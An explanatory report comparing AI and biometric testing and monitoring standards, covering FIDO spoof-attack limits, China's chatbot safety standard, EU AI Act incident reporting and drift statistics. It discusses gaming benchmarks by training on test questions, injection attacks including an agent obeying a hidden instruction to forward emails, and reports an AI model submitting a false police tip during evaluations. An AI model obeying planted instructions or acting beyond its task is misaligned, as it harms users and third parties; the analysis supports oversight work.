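Fixed numbers are also easier to enforce. Under the assessment method in China's standard, a service with 899 acceptable answers out of 1,000 is non-compliant, and the provider can't argue that its own risk assessment justified a lower mark. But the authority still has to apply the rule. In a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

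Contradictions between numbers are also much easier to notice than contradictions between two uses of a word like "appropriate". FIDO's table of requirements sets the false accept limit for level 2 at 1 percent, while a later clause sets it at 1 in 10,000. The sample size for that level fits the 1 percent figure, so the later clause is probably wrong.

A fixed limit also sets a minimum level of performance that every certified product must meet. Because test results vary, the FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit. If a product's true acceptance rate were 4 percent for every kind of fake, and all attempts were independent, it would still exceed 10 errors for at least one of the 14 kinds about 43 percent of the time. At a true rate of 3 percent, this would happen about 8 percent of the time. A vendor that wants to be fairly sure of meeting the 7 percent limit therefore needs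 a true rate below half of it.

A 2018 FIDO draft allowed acceptance rates of up to 20 percent for most kinds of fake and 50 percent for the rest. The 2020 version lowered the limit to 7 percent, and the 2021 version added an easier level at 15 percent. An industry body can therefore tighten its limits as technology improves, but it can also add a looser tier.

Vendors use the scheme. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* reports over a thousand products certified across FIDO's programmes, which include one for checking identity documents. This shows that vendors will accept fixed tests when customers value the result, but not that fraud has fallen.

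### Training to the test

A company that knows the test questions can train its model on them, as the office assistant's provider could with its 500 listed documents. China's standard comes close to recommending this. One measure it suggests for making a model safer is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to optimise the model, and retest. The standard does not require the assessor to keep the training questions separate from those in the official test.

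A model that gives acceptable answers to 80 percent of new questions could reach the 90 percent pass mark if its provider trained it to answer half the bank perfectly, even with no improvement on the other half. Monthly updates help only if they replace enough of the questions, and the standard sets no minimum share to replace.

FIDO's procedure carries a similar risk because the laboratory must give the vendor the recipes and materials for the fakes "well in advance of testing". A vendor could tune its detector to a particular brand of wood glue and leave it weak against others. Sharing the recipes lets vendors check that the test is fair and fix weaknesses before it starts, but it also makes a pass stronger evidence about the 14 recipes than about fakes in general.

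These are opportunities to game a test, and don't prove that any company has done so. There is better evidence that a good score on known attacks may not carry over to new ones. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had held up well against static tests, and ISO/IEC warns that error rates for one set of fakes can't be assumed to apply to another.

One remedy is to keep some of the test attacks secret. *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)*, a guide by the face-recognition company Paravision, describes how NIST did this when reporting its tests of detection software. NIST described attacks that several vendors' products had detected well, such as a flexible silicone mask, but not six types that the products had mostly missed. Vendors therefore couldn't train their software specifically against those six, and criminals couldn't copy them. But buyers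 can't tell which attacks the software misses.

### Outdated attacks and false assurance

Attackers can also use a method that the test doesn't cover. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a deepfake or an old recording straight into the software. Testing with masks held up to the camera can't detect this weakness. FIDO requires the vendor of a selfie check to document how the check is protected against injection, but the laboratory only verifies the documentation. The FIDO Alliance says that future drafts may include having the laboratory try to break in.

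Other bodies have started to address injection attacks. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers tests of injection attack detection, and the French company Unissey reported complying with it in late 2024. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification* reported in 2025 that the international equivalent was still a working draft. Under a scheme without such tests, a product can score very well against masks and still have no protection against injection.

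FIDO added deepfake videos to its presentation attacks in 2023, so fixed attack lists can be kept up to date if someone maintains them.

Even when a product is tested against current attacks, a customer who sees only its certificate would probably underestimate how high the risk could be. FIDO requires selfie checks to stop a user after five attempts. If a product accepts 7 percent of fakes of a certain kind, and each attempt were independent, an attacker using that kind would succeed within five attempts about 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.93⁵). The real figure is likely lower, because repeated attempts with the same fake tend to have the same result.

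The test is also small. A system that accepts ten fakes out of 150 passes, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its acceptance rate runs from roughly 3 to 12 percent, even assuming the attempts are independent. FIDO's rule for fakes, unlike its rule for false accepts, uses the observed rate without a confidence margin.

### What general-purpose AI lacks

A biometric check only accepts or rejects a person's claimed identity, so a tester can see at once whether an attack worked. A general-purpose assistant can fail by leaking a file, sending an email or giving dangerous advice, and some of these failures are more serious than others.

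Even a broad task can have a pass mark. China's standard covers chatbots that answer questions on almost any subject, but its pass mark depends on a narrower test of whether an answer contains one of 31 listed risks. Because the test checks only answers, it misses much of what an AI agent does. For example, an agent could follow a hidden instruction and forward a user's emails without producing any answer that counts as harmful.

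Biometric testers also work from a list of attacks that is far from complete. ISO/IEC estimates that tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint could easily be defined by varying properties such as material, age and moisture. FIDO tests 14 kinds and still sets a limit. The difficulty of listing every attack therefore does not fully explain why AI has no pass mark.

The better explanation is that attacks on language models are easier to change. A laboratory or a criminal has to make a fake finger by hand and carry it to the sensor, while a program can try thousands of variations on a hidden instruction and keep the ones that work. So a list of 14 prompts would go out of date much sooner than a list of 14 recipes for fake fingers.

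FIDO's other advantage is its system of accredited laboratories, which for selfie checks includes Ingenium Biometrics and TÜV Informationstechnik, according to Biometric Update. FIDO approves the fakes each laboratory chooses and tries to keep the tests roughly equivalent across laboratories. China's standard is meant as a reference for outside evaluators, but it has no comparable procedure for making their question banks equally hard. For AI agents, CAISI and Gray Swan already attack models from several developers, but not as part of a certification scheme with a common pass mark.

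FIDO's rule on tailored fakes suggests a compromise for agents. A standard could fix the attacker's goals, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate, then let an accredited laboratory develop its own attacks against each product. Providers couldn't train on the exact attacks, and the pass mark would still be the same for everyone. However, results would be less consistent between laboratories. ISO/IEC warns that different testers may get different error rates even with the same kind of fake. A product could therefore pass at one laboratory and fail at a more skilled one.

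## What the standards say about monitoring after release

A system that passes every test before release can still fail later, as its users, inputs and attackers change. A company that must monitor its system needs to know who should do it, what to measure and how often, which results should raise an alarm, how to respond, and whom to tell and by when.

An invented clause for a lender shows how monitoring requirements could be made concrete: "Each month, the lender shall compare predicted with actual defaults among loans that are a year old. If actual defaults exceed predictions by more than a fifth two months in a row, it shall suspend automatic approvals within two days and tell the regulator within 15 days." Real standards often include a reporting deadline like the one in this clause, but they seldom specify how often to monitor or what threshold should trigger action.

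### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 72*, a consolidated text of the amended AI Act, makes the provider mainly responsible for monitoring. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15. The provider therefore has to watch for new attacks as well as drift, rather than just wait for complaints.

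Article 72 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which metrics to monitor, how often to check them, or what result should trigger an alarm. It requires the monitoring system to be "proportionate" to the technology and the risks. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, so a provider checking for continued compliance will mostly compare the system with a level it chose itself.

Deployers hold much of the relevant data. The seller of CV-ranking software doesn't normally see whom its customers hire or how those people perform in the job. Article 72 says only that deployers "may" supply data. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers, in paragraph 5, to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and inform the provider where relevant. The provider writes those instructions, so it largely decides how much its customers have to monitor.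 The instructions could tell an employer to compare the software's rankings with its recruiters' own every quarter, or only to "remain attentive", which gives the employer no concrete task.

Paragraph 5 is firmer about how a deployer must respond to a possible risk. A deployer that has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and must suspend use. The required response is clear, but the trigger is vague, since "reason to consider" could mean one odd result or a year of bad statistics.

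Banks and other regulated financial institutions fulfil the deployer's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. The Act therefore adds no monitoring method of its own for banks that use credit-scoring software.

The Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The six-month minimum is one of the few numbers in these articles that concern the evidence rather than the report. Six months may be too short to detect concept drift. For example, an employer could delete the record of how a system ranked job applicants before it knows whether the person it hired was any good.

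### The monitoring-plan template

The provider's monitoring must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan, with a list of the elements the plan had to include, by 2 February 2026. That date passed while legislators were debating the Commission's proposal to drop the binding template. The July amendment then replaced it with a voluntary template, due only three months before the duties for recruitment and credit-scoring systems begin.

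A binding template could have required every provider to state a metric, an interval and an alarm level, even if it didn't set the level itself. Authorities could then have compared the plans of similar products. A voluntary template can include the same fields, but providers can ignore them.

The amendment also left it unclear whether providers that already monitor their products under other EU product laws must use the template. Under the article, they may build the AI Act's elements into their existing plans "using the template". The European Union calls the template voluntary in the amendment's recitals, so presumably these providers can do without it too, but this isn't explicit in the article.

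It is also unclear when the monitoring duties will take practical effect. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and also the requirements with which providers must evaluate their continuous compliance. The duties may therefore be formally in force but have almost no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

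### What the quality management standard adds

EN 18286 is the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October. The draft that went to public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), sets out the monitoring duty in far more detail than the Act. The final text may differ in wording and numbering. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) refers to a clause 9.7, but the draft stops at 9.6.

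Clause 9.1 is less relevant than its heading, "Deployment, operation and monitoring", suggests. It requires providers to identify each version of a system and trace it to the businesses they supplied, which helps when a fault affects only one version. The part on operation and monitoring is about customer support. It recommends, but does not require, that providers offer support channels, diagnostic tools and a way for deployers to pass on feedback about risks.

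Clause 9.3, on changes, requires providers to keep each system under "recurrent review" so that they notice unintended changes as well as planned ones. It doesn't specify how often they should review the system.

Clause 9.4 requires the provider to define the scope of its monitoring, plan an approach, gather information from sources such as logs, deployers and complaints, and track whether its safety measures work. It may track this with "qualitative or quantitative indicators", so it could in principle rely on customer interviews and never calculate an error rate. Where the provider can't detect problems without the deployer's help, it must put any monitoring requirements needed to reduce risk in the instructions for use. It must also consider including technical requirements and recommended tools. This partly fills the gap left by Article 26, because the provider must tell deployers about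 necessary checks that only they can make.

Unlike the Act, the draft requires procedures that define, "as applicable", what counts as a breach of the provider's quality objectives (clause 9.4.7). A breach can be a single event, a number of events over a period, or "time-based performance deviations and shifts", which is a fair description of drift. An auditor could therefore reject a monitoring plan that sets no alarm level. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's summary, describes the result as "clear thresholds and triggers for corrective action", but the provider chooses the thresholds and may also define how far they can acceptably be exceeded. A seller of road-sign software could set its limit at 5 percent errors and tolerate up to 7 percent, so an error rate of 6 percent would not count as a breach.

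After a breach the provider must control and correct the problem, deal with its consequences, look for the cause, check whether other systems have the same fault, and review whether the fix worked. Except for incident reports, the draft sets no time limit for any of this beyond requiring prompt action.

### ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and US federal agencies

The ISO/IEC 42001 control on operation and monitoring requires an organisation to define and document what it needs for the ongoing operation of an AI system. This should include at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The accompanying guidance, which is optional, mentions data drift and concept drift as reasons why a system's performance can change. The standard's general clause on performance evaluation requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when. A certified company should therefore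 have a documented monitoring interval, but it may have chosen a year.

Another control requires a plan for communicating incidents to users, again without a deadline. Naderi and colleagues, who work for the British certifier BSI, find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents to authorities. They describe the standard's counterpart to post-market monitoring as "organizational performance evaluation". An organisation could therefore show an auditor a working review process even if one of its products had been getting worse for months.

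NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has two entries on monitoring after release. Measure 2.4 calls for a company to monitor a system's functionality and behaviour in production. Manage 4.1 calls for the company to implement a post-deployment monitoring plan that provides for input from users, ways to appeal or override a decision, incident response, recovery, change management and taking the system out of service. The list covers responses to a problem well but doesn't include any measurements.

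NIST's Playbook, a collection of voluntary suggestions that accompanies the framework, is more concrete. For Measure 2.4, it suggests comparing performance in production with results from before release, testing statistically whether inputs or outputs have shifted, and setting up alerts for differences. It names control limits and confidence intervals as ways to define an anomaly. An engineer could start work from this, but would have to choose the statistic, the limit and the interval.

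Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, is binding on US federal agencies. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must monitor these systems through testing and periodic human review, and the monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the context of use. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

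The memorandum sets no metric or alarm level and gives the interval only as "periodic". Its 2024 predecessor, M-24-10, required a human review at least once a year and after significant modifications. An annual review is a weak requirement for a system that attackers can probe every day, but anyone could check whether it had happened. As with the AI Act's template, a revision meant to reduce burdens removed one of the few specific terms in the monitoring rules.

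### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The texts become much more exact once something has gone badly wrong. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also has a final deadline, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident:

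- two days for a widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The provider may submit an incomplete first report. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, and the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

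Providers normally report an incident to the authority of the country where it occurred. Since the amendment, many providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model report instead to the AI Office, which passes the information on. Providers of medical devices, and providers in some sectors with equivalent reporting rules, have to report only fundamental-rights incidents under the Act.

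Drift alone does not trigger any of these deadlines. If a credit model's error rate doubles, the provider may have a duty to correct it, but this is not a serious incident until the errors cause one of the listed harms.

Clause 9.5 of EN 18286's enquiry draft repeats the law's reporting deadlines, but it doesn't specify when each period begins and it omits widespread infringements from the two-day category. A provider that copied the draft's list into its procedures could give itself 15 days to report a widespread infringement, which the law requires it to report within two. However, the draft separately requires providers to meet any timescale set by regulation.

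The EU AI Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers to report them "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission published a matching report form in November 2025.

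The code is also one of the few texts here with a fixed review interval. A signatory must generally send the AI Office an updated safety report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The signatory chooses what to measure between reports, though the code suggests methods such as user feedback and rewards for finding bugs.

Two American states have set deadlines for developers of the largest models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally,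 every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, that period began when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul, announcing the signing in December, described the period as running from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A developer that investigates slowly could make that determination weeks after learning of the incident, so the 72-hour limit isn't necessarily stricter than California's 15 days.

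### Medical devices and automated vehicles

Some product regulators go further. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device with AI software submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts: a description of the changes the maker expects to make, a protocol for developing and testing them that includes acceptance criteria, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol.

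A hypothetical plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow the maker to retrain the software for new scanners if it still finds at least 92 percent of strokes in a fixed set of 1,000 scans. If an update finds only 91 percent, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker sets the threshold, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, but a regulator reviews it before it takes effect and can reject it if it is too lenient.

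Clause 9.3.4 of the EN 18286 draft closely resembles the FDA's scheme. It describes the same three elements, and the testing procedure can include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures" for accepting results. But the draft says only that providers "can" prepare these elements. And where providers assess their own compliance, outsiders might not see the limits before the provider starts relying on them.

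The FDA's plans, though, apply only when the maker changes the software, so they don't amount to a monitoring regime. If a hospital buys different scanners and the unchanged software starts missing strokes, the acceptance criteria for updates won't reveal the problem.

The UN's vehicle rules deal more directly with systems in use. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, which drives a car on motorways without the driver's constant attention. To get approval for a vehicle type, the manufacturer must show that it has processes to monitor safety-relevant incidents and collisions caused by the system, to find and close safety gaps after vehicles are on the road, and to update the vehicles. The manufacturer must also report critical incidents to the approval authority. Each vehicle must automatically record certain events, including when the system switches on or off, asks the driver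 to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision.

The regulation therefore specifies much of what the vehicle records, and the manufacturer doesn't decide afterwards whether a collision was worth logging. The UN's guidelines on validating automated driving systems also distinguish quick reports of critical occurrences from periodic reports of aggregated data, such as occurrences per hour or per kilometre driven. One purpose of this reporting is to check whether vehicles on the road are as safe as the assessment before approval concluded. In January 2026, the responsible UN working party endorsed the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which also includes in-service monitoring and reporting.

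Even these rules set no general threshold, such as a number of emergency manoeuvres per 10,000 kilometres above which a manufacturer must withdraw the system. They do provide the count and denominator needed to calculate a rate, and an authority needs both to set such a threshold.

### The texts compared

"Delegated" means that the company or agency sets the value. The column on measurement frequency leaves out reports that follow an incident.

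| Text | Who monitors | What they measure | How often | Alarm level | Action | Deadline for telling authorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Provider | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout lifetime; no interval | None | Investigate and correct | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Whatever the instructions specify | Left to the instructions | "Reason to consider" there is a risk | Suspend use | "Without undue delay"; immediately for serious incidents |
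| prEN 18286 (enquiry draft) | Provider, with deployers' help | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated, but must exist where applicable | Correct, find cause, review | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated | General duty to correct | None |
| NIST, Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1 | Company, voluntarily | Functionality and behaviour | None | None | Topics for a plan | None |
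| M-25-21 | Federal agency | Performance, security and adverse impacts | "Periodic" | None | Mitigate; stop use if non-compliant | None |
| EU code of practice | Signatory | Examples only | Report updated about every six months | Delegated, as risk tiers | Reduce risk, restrict or withdraw | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Delegated | Risk summary about every three months | Delegated | Delegated | 24 hours or 15 days |
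| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated | Delegated | 72 hours |
| FDA change control plan | Device maker | Performance of each planned update | At each update | In the plan; FDA reviews it | Don't release the update | Separate device rules |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Vehicle maker | Listed events, recorded automatically | Continuous recording | Critical incidents | Close safety gaps, update vehicles | When critical incidents occur |

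The laws on incidents and the code of practice all set reporting deadlines in days or hours, but none sets a drift metric or an alarm level. ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and M-25-21 are general even about deadlines. The code and SB 53 also set intervals, but only for documents the company sends to an authority. Only the FDA's plans in the table contain numerical performance limits that an authority has reviewed, and each limit applies to a single device.

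### When the clock starts

Most of these deadlines start when the company becomes "aware" of an incident, "discovers" it or "determines" that it occurred. A company that doesn't look for incidents may therefore never trigger a deadline.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a provider checks for harm every m days and finds an incident only at the next check, then uses the whole reporting period of d days. If incidents are equally likely on any day, the average time from incident to report is

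m/2 + d.

With annual checks and a 15-day reporting deadline, an authority hears about a problem after about 198 days on average. Cutting the deadline to two days reduces this delay only to about 185 days, while keeping the 15-day deadline but checking every month reduces it to 30. The texts mostly regulate the reporting deadline, although the time between checks has a much larger effect on the delay.

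Providers also learn of incidents from customers, victims and journalists, so the formula is exaggerated in that respect. The AI Act also requires deployers to report serious incidents to the provider immediately. But these channels work best for harm that somebody notices, and an applicant usually has no way of knowing that a drifting model has wrongly rejected them.

A provider that does not look for incidents may also be breaching Article 72, which requires active monitoring. This is the best answer to the objection. An authority could certainly use Article 72 against a provider that does no monitoring, but would find it harder to use against one that checks once a year and calls that proportionate. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an "early warning system" for harmful patterns, but how early the warning comes depends mainly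 on how often the provider chooses to check.

A 2026 case shows how long detection can take even at a company with plenty of expertise. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. It described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

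Article 73 wouldn't have applied to the tip, because it arose in Anthropic's evaluations or internal use and not in a product regulated as high-risk. The tip also caused none of the harms that the Act lists, and it probably falls well short of California's definition of a "critical safety incident". If a 15-day deadline had applied from the day the model sent the tip, it would have expired about six weeks before the delay ended. If the deadline had instead run from discovery, it would not have started until someone at Anthropic noticed the tip.

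Regulators can close part of this gap without choosing an alarm level. The UN's automatic event records preserve evidence even if no one is monitoring at the time. US rules on reporting device incidents define awareness more broadly. For the most urgent reports, a manufacturer's reporting deadline can start running when a responsible employee learns from any information, including a trend analysis, that the company must act to prevent serious harm. Neither rule requires a company to run the trend analysis. An AI law could do so by setting a minimum frequency for log reviews, such as every 30 days for agents that can send messages to outsiders, and letting the provider choose the statistic.

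## How drift and attacks are detected in running systems

Engineers have good statistical methods for detecting changes in a system's inputs. Detecting that its answers have become wrong is harder, because the correct answers are often available only months later, or never.

### The monitoring loop

Most monitoring follows the same loop:

1. The team chooses a reference sample, usually the training data or a period when the system worked well.
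2. It collects live data over a window, such as a day or a month.
3. It computes a statistic that measures how far the live data differ from the reference.
4. It compares the statistic with an alarm level.
5. If the statistic exceeds that level, someone looks for the cause.
6. The team acts, for instance by retraining the model on newer data or rolling back to an earlier version.

The right action depends on the cause. Retraining helps if the customers have changed, and rolling back helps if a faulty update caused the problem. Sometimes the fault is in the measurement. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for marketing purposes, every applicant gains an enquiry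 and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. A real change in the applicants could produce the same statistic, so a person has to investigate.

Retraining on live data can also make an attack worse, because the data may include records that an attacker planted. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends matching the response to the level of risk, from review and recalibration up to restricting or withdrawing the system.

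### The population stability index

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their applicants still resemble the people in the training data. The analyst sorts a feature into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e),

where e is a bin's share of the reference sample and a is its share of the live data.

Suppose 50 percent of a lender's applicants used to have high incomes, 30 percent middle and 20 percent low. After an advertising campaign aimed at students, the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent:

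| Income | e | a | (a − e) · ln(a / e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

Du Pisanie and colleagues trace a rule of thumb for interpreting these values to Lewis, a credit-scoring author. Under this rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender's 0.063 therefore counts as no substantial change, even though the share of low-income applicants has grown by half.

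If the shares move on to 30, 30 and 40 percent, the share of low-income applicants has doubled and the index reaches 0.241. That is still a "small" change on Lewis's scale, but it would set off an alarm at 0.2, which *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) calls the standard industry setting.

The result also depends on which reference the monitor uses. If one percentage point of the lender's applicants moves from the high to the low band each month, the original shares shift to 30, 30 and 40 percent in 20 months. Over that period, a monitor that compares each month with the one before never shows a value above 0.001, while one that keeps the original reference reaches 0.241.

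Small samples cause the opposite problem, because chance alone can bring the index close to the alarm level. When nothing has changed, the index averages about (k − 1)/m, where k is the number of bins and m is the number of live records, provided the reference sample is much larger. With ten bins and 50 live records, that average is 0.18.

Singh tested this on a census dataset with 14 features by drawing a random batch every day for 30 simulated days, so that any alarm was false. With the alarm level set at 0.2, the PSI raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with batches of 150, on fewer than two with batches of 200, and on none with batches of 300 or more. If a small clinic used the same alarm level as a national bank, its smaller batches would cause more false alarms, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them.

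### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes sample size into account. For every value x, it compares the share of each sample at or below x, and its statistic is the largest difference:

D = maxₓ |F_reference(x) − F_live(x)|.

With two samples of n records each, a change is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if D exceeds about 1.358 · √(2/n). If both samples come from the same population, the test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

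In the lender's first shift, D is 0.1, because 20 percent of the old applicants and 30 percent of the new ones fall in the low band. With 1,000 records in each sample, the critical distance is 0.061, so the KS test flags the shift, although the PSI doesn't. With 100 records in each, the critical distance is 0.19, so the KS test doesn't flag the same shift.

With a million records in each sample, the critical distance for the KS test is only 0.002, so the test flags changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50 percent male when it built its model and 50.5 percent male in a later sample of 100,000. The KS test rejects stability, with a p-value of 0.15 percent if the original shares are treated as exact. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001. Some banks re-score millions of customers a month, and du Pisanie and colleagues say the test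 is unpopular in credit scoring because samples are this large.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes calculating a standard error for the PSI, so that analysts can test it for significance instead of relying on a rule of thumb. The paper presents this as new, but du Pisanie and colleagues had already described earlier work that derived critical values for the PSI. Such a test would fix the false alarms in small samples, but it would share the KS test's sensitivity in large ones.

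It is more useful for a large bank to ask whether a change is big enough to matter. One measure in du Pisanie and colleagues' review is the largest relative change in any bin, which the bank compares with a limit it sets according to how much it could lose. For the lender's first shift, the measure is 50 percent, because the low-income share rose from 0.2 to 0.3. The measure reacts too strongly to tiny bins, but the limit is openly a business decision.

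Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. If a monitor ran 14 independent tests at the 5 percent level every day and raised an alarm whenever any of them fired, it would raise a false alarm on about half of all days. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which makes real changes harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it, so the experiment is poor evidence for that claim.

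### Detecting change in a stream

The PSI and the KS test compare two fixed batches, so someone has to choose the window length. A short window gives noisy results, and a long one dilutes a recent change with older data. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a detector that adjusts the window length automatically.

ADWIN reads a stream of numbers, such as 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one, and keeps the most recent in a window. As new numbers arrive, it tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it reports a change and drops old data. In the basic version,

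ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ is the false-alarm probability that the user will accept at each check.

With 1,000 predictions in each part and δ at 5 percent, ε is about 0.11, so an increase in the error rate from 5 to 17 percent would trigger the detector, but an increase to 12 percent would not. With 10,000 predictions in each part, ε falls to about 0.04, and the increase to 12 percent would also trigger it. The window grows while the error rate is stable, which makes the detector more sensitive, and shrinks when the rate changes, which lets the detector adapt.

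Users therefore don't have to guess how fast the data will change, and Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on false alarms and missed changes. But users still have to choose δ, and tracking errors requires knowing which predictions were wrong.

### When the inputs look normal

Concept drift can make a model worse without changing its inputs at all. Suppose the lender's applicants stay at 50 percent high, 30 percent middle and 20 percent low income. Its model predicts that the first two groups will repay and the third will default. A recession then hits the industries that employ middle-income applicants:

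| Income | Share | Prediction | Default rate before | Default rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50% | Repays | 2% | 2% |
| Middle | 30% | Repays | 10% | 40% |
| Low | 20% | Defaults | 60% | 60% |

The model's accuracy falls from 88 to 79 percent, but the PSI and the KS distance are both zero because the shares haven't changed. Monitoring the model's predictions doesn't reveal the drop either, since the same applicants get the same predictions as before. To detect it, the lender has to see outcomes, which engineers call labels.

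The outcomes needed to check a loan model's predictions arrive slowly. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5 percent and waits 12 months to see whether about five default. Even then, chance makes the result hard to interpret. If the prediction is right, there is about a 97 percent chance that between one and nine customers will default. If the true risk has doubled to 10 percent, there is still about a 45 percent chance that nine or fewer will.

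With monthly checks and a 15-day reporting deadline, a one-year wait for labels raises the average time before an authority hears of a problem from 30 days to 395. The lender can shorten the wait by watching for early signs, such as missed first payments, but it then has to show that these still predict default.

Some labels never arrive. If the lender rejects its low-income applicants, it can't find out whether they would have repaid, so it would miss a change that made them more likely to repay. In a hospital, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if doctors treat the patient and the predicted illness never develops. Workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues raised the related question of how a tight loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring.

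### Language models in use

A language model's inputs are hard to sort into categories such as income bands, and many of its answers have no single correct label, so companies can instead grade a sample of real answers, repeat a fixed set of tests, and run classifiers to detect attacks.

In sampled grading, people or another language model score a random selection of conversations. Detecting a modest decline requires a large sample. A company needs about 3,800 graded answers from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2 to 3 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. At two minutes an answer, grading takes roughly 127 hours per period.

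A model judge is cheaper but makes errors of its own. If its vendor updates it, scores may change even though the monitored product hasn't, so the company should keep some human-graded answers and regularly run the judge on them.

Reading conversations also raises privacy problems. Rao and colleagues discuss Clio, an Anthropic tool that reports patterns across many conversations. It reports less detail to protect privacy, and it can't establish for certain what a user intended.

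A regression test runs the same prompts through the system at regular intervals and compares the results. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the results suggests a change in the model, its settings or its safeguards, rather than in how people use it. For the same reason, the test can't detect when customers find a new use for the product or attackers find a new trick.

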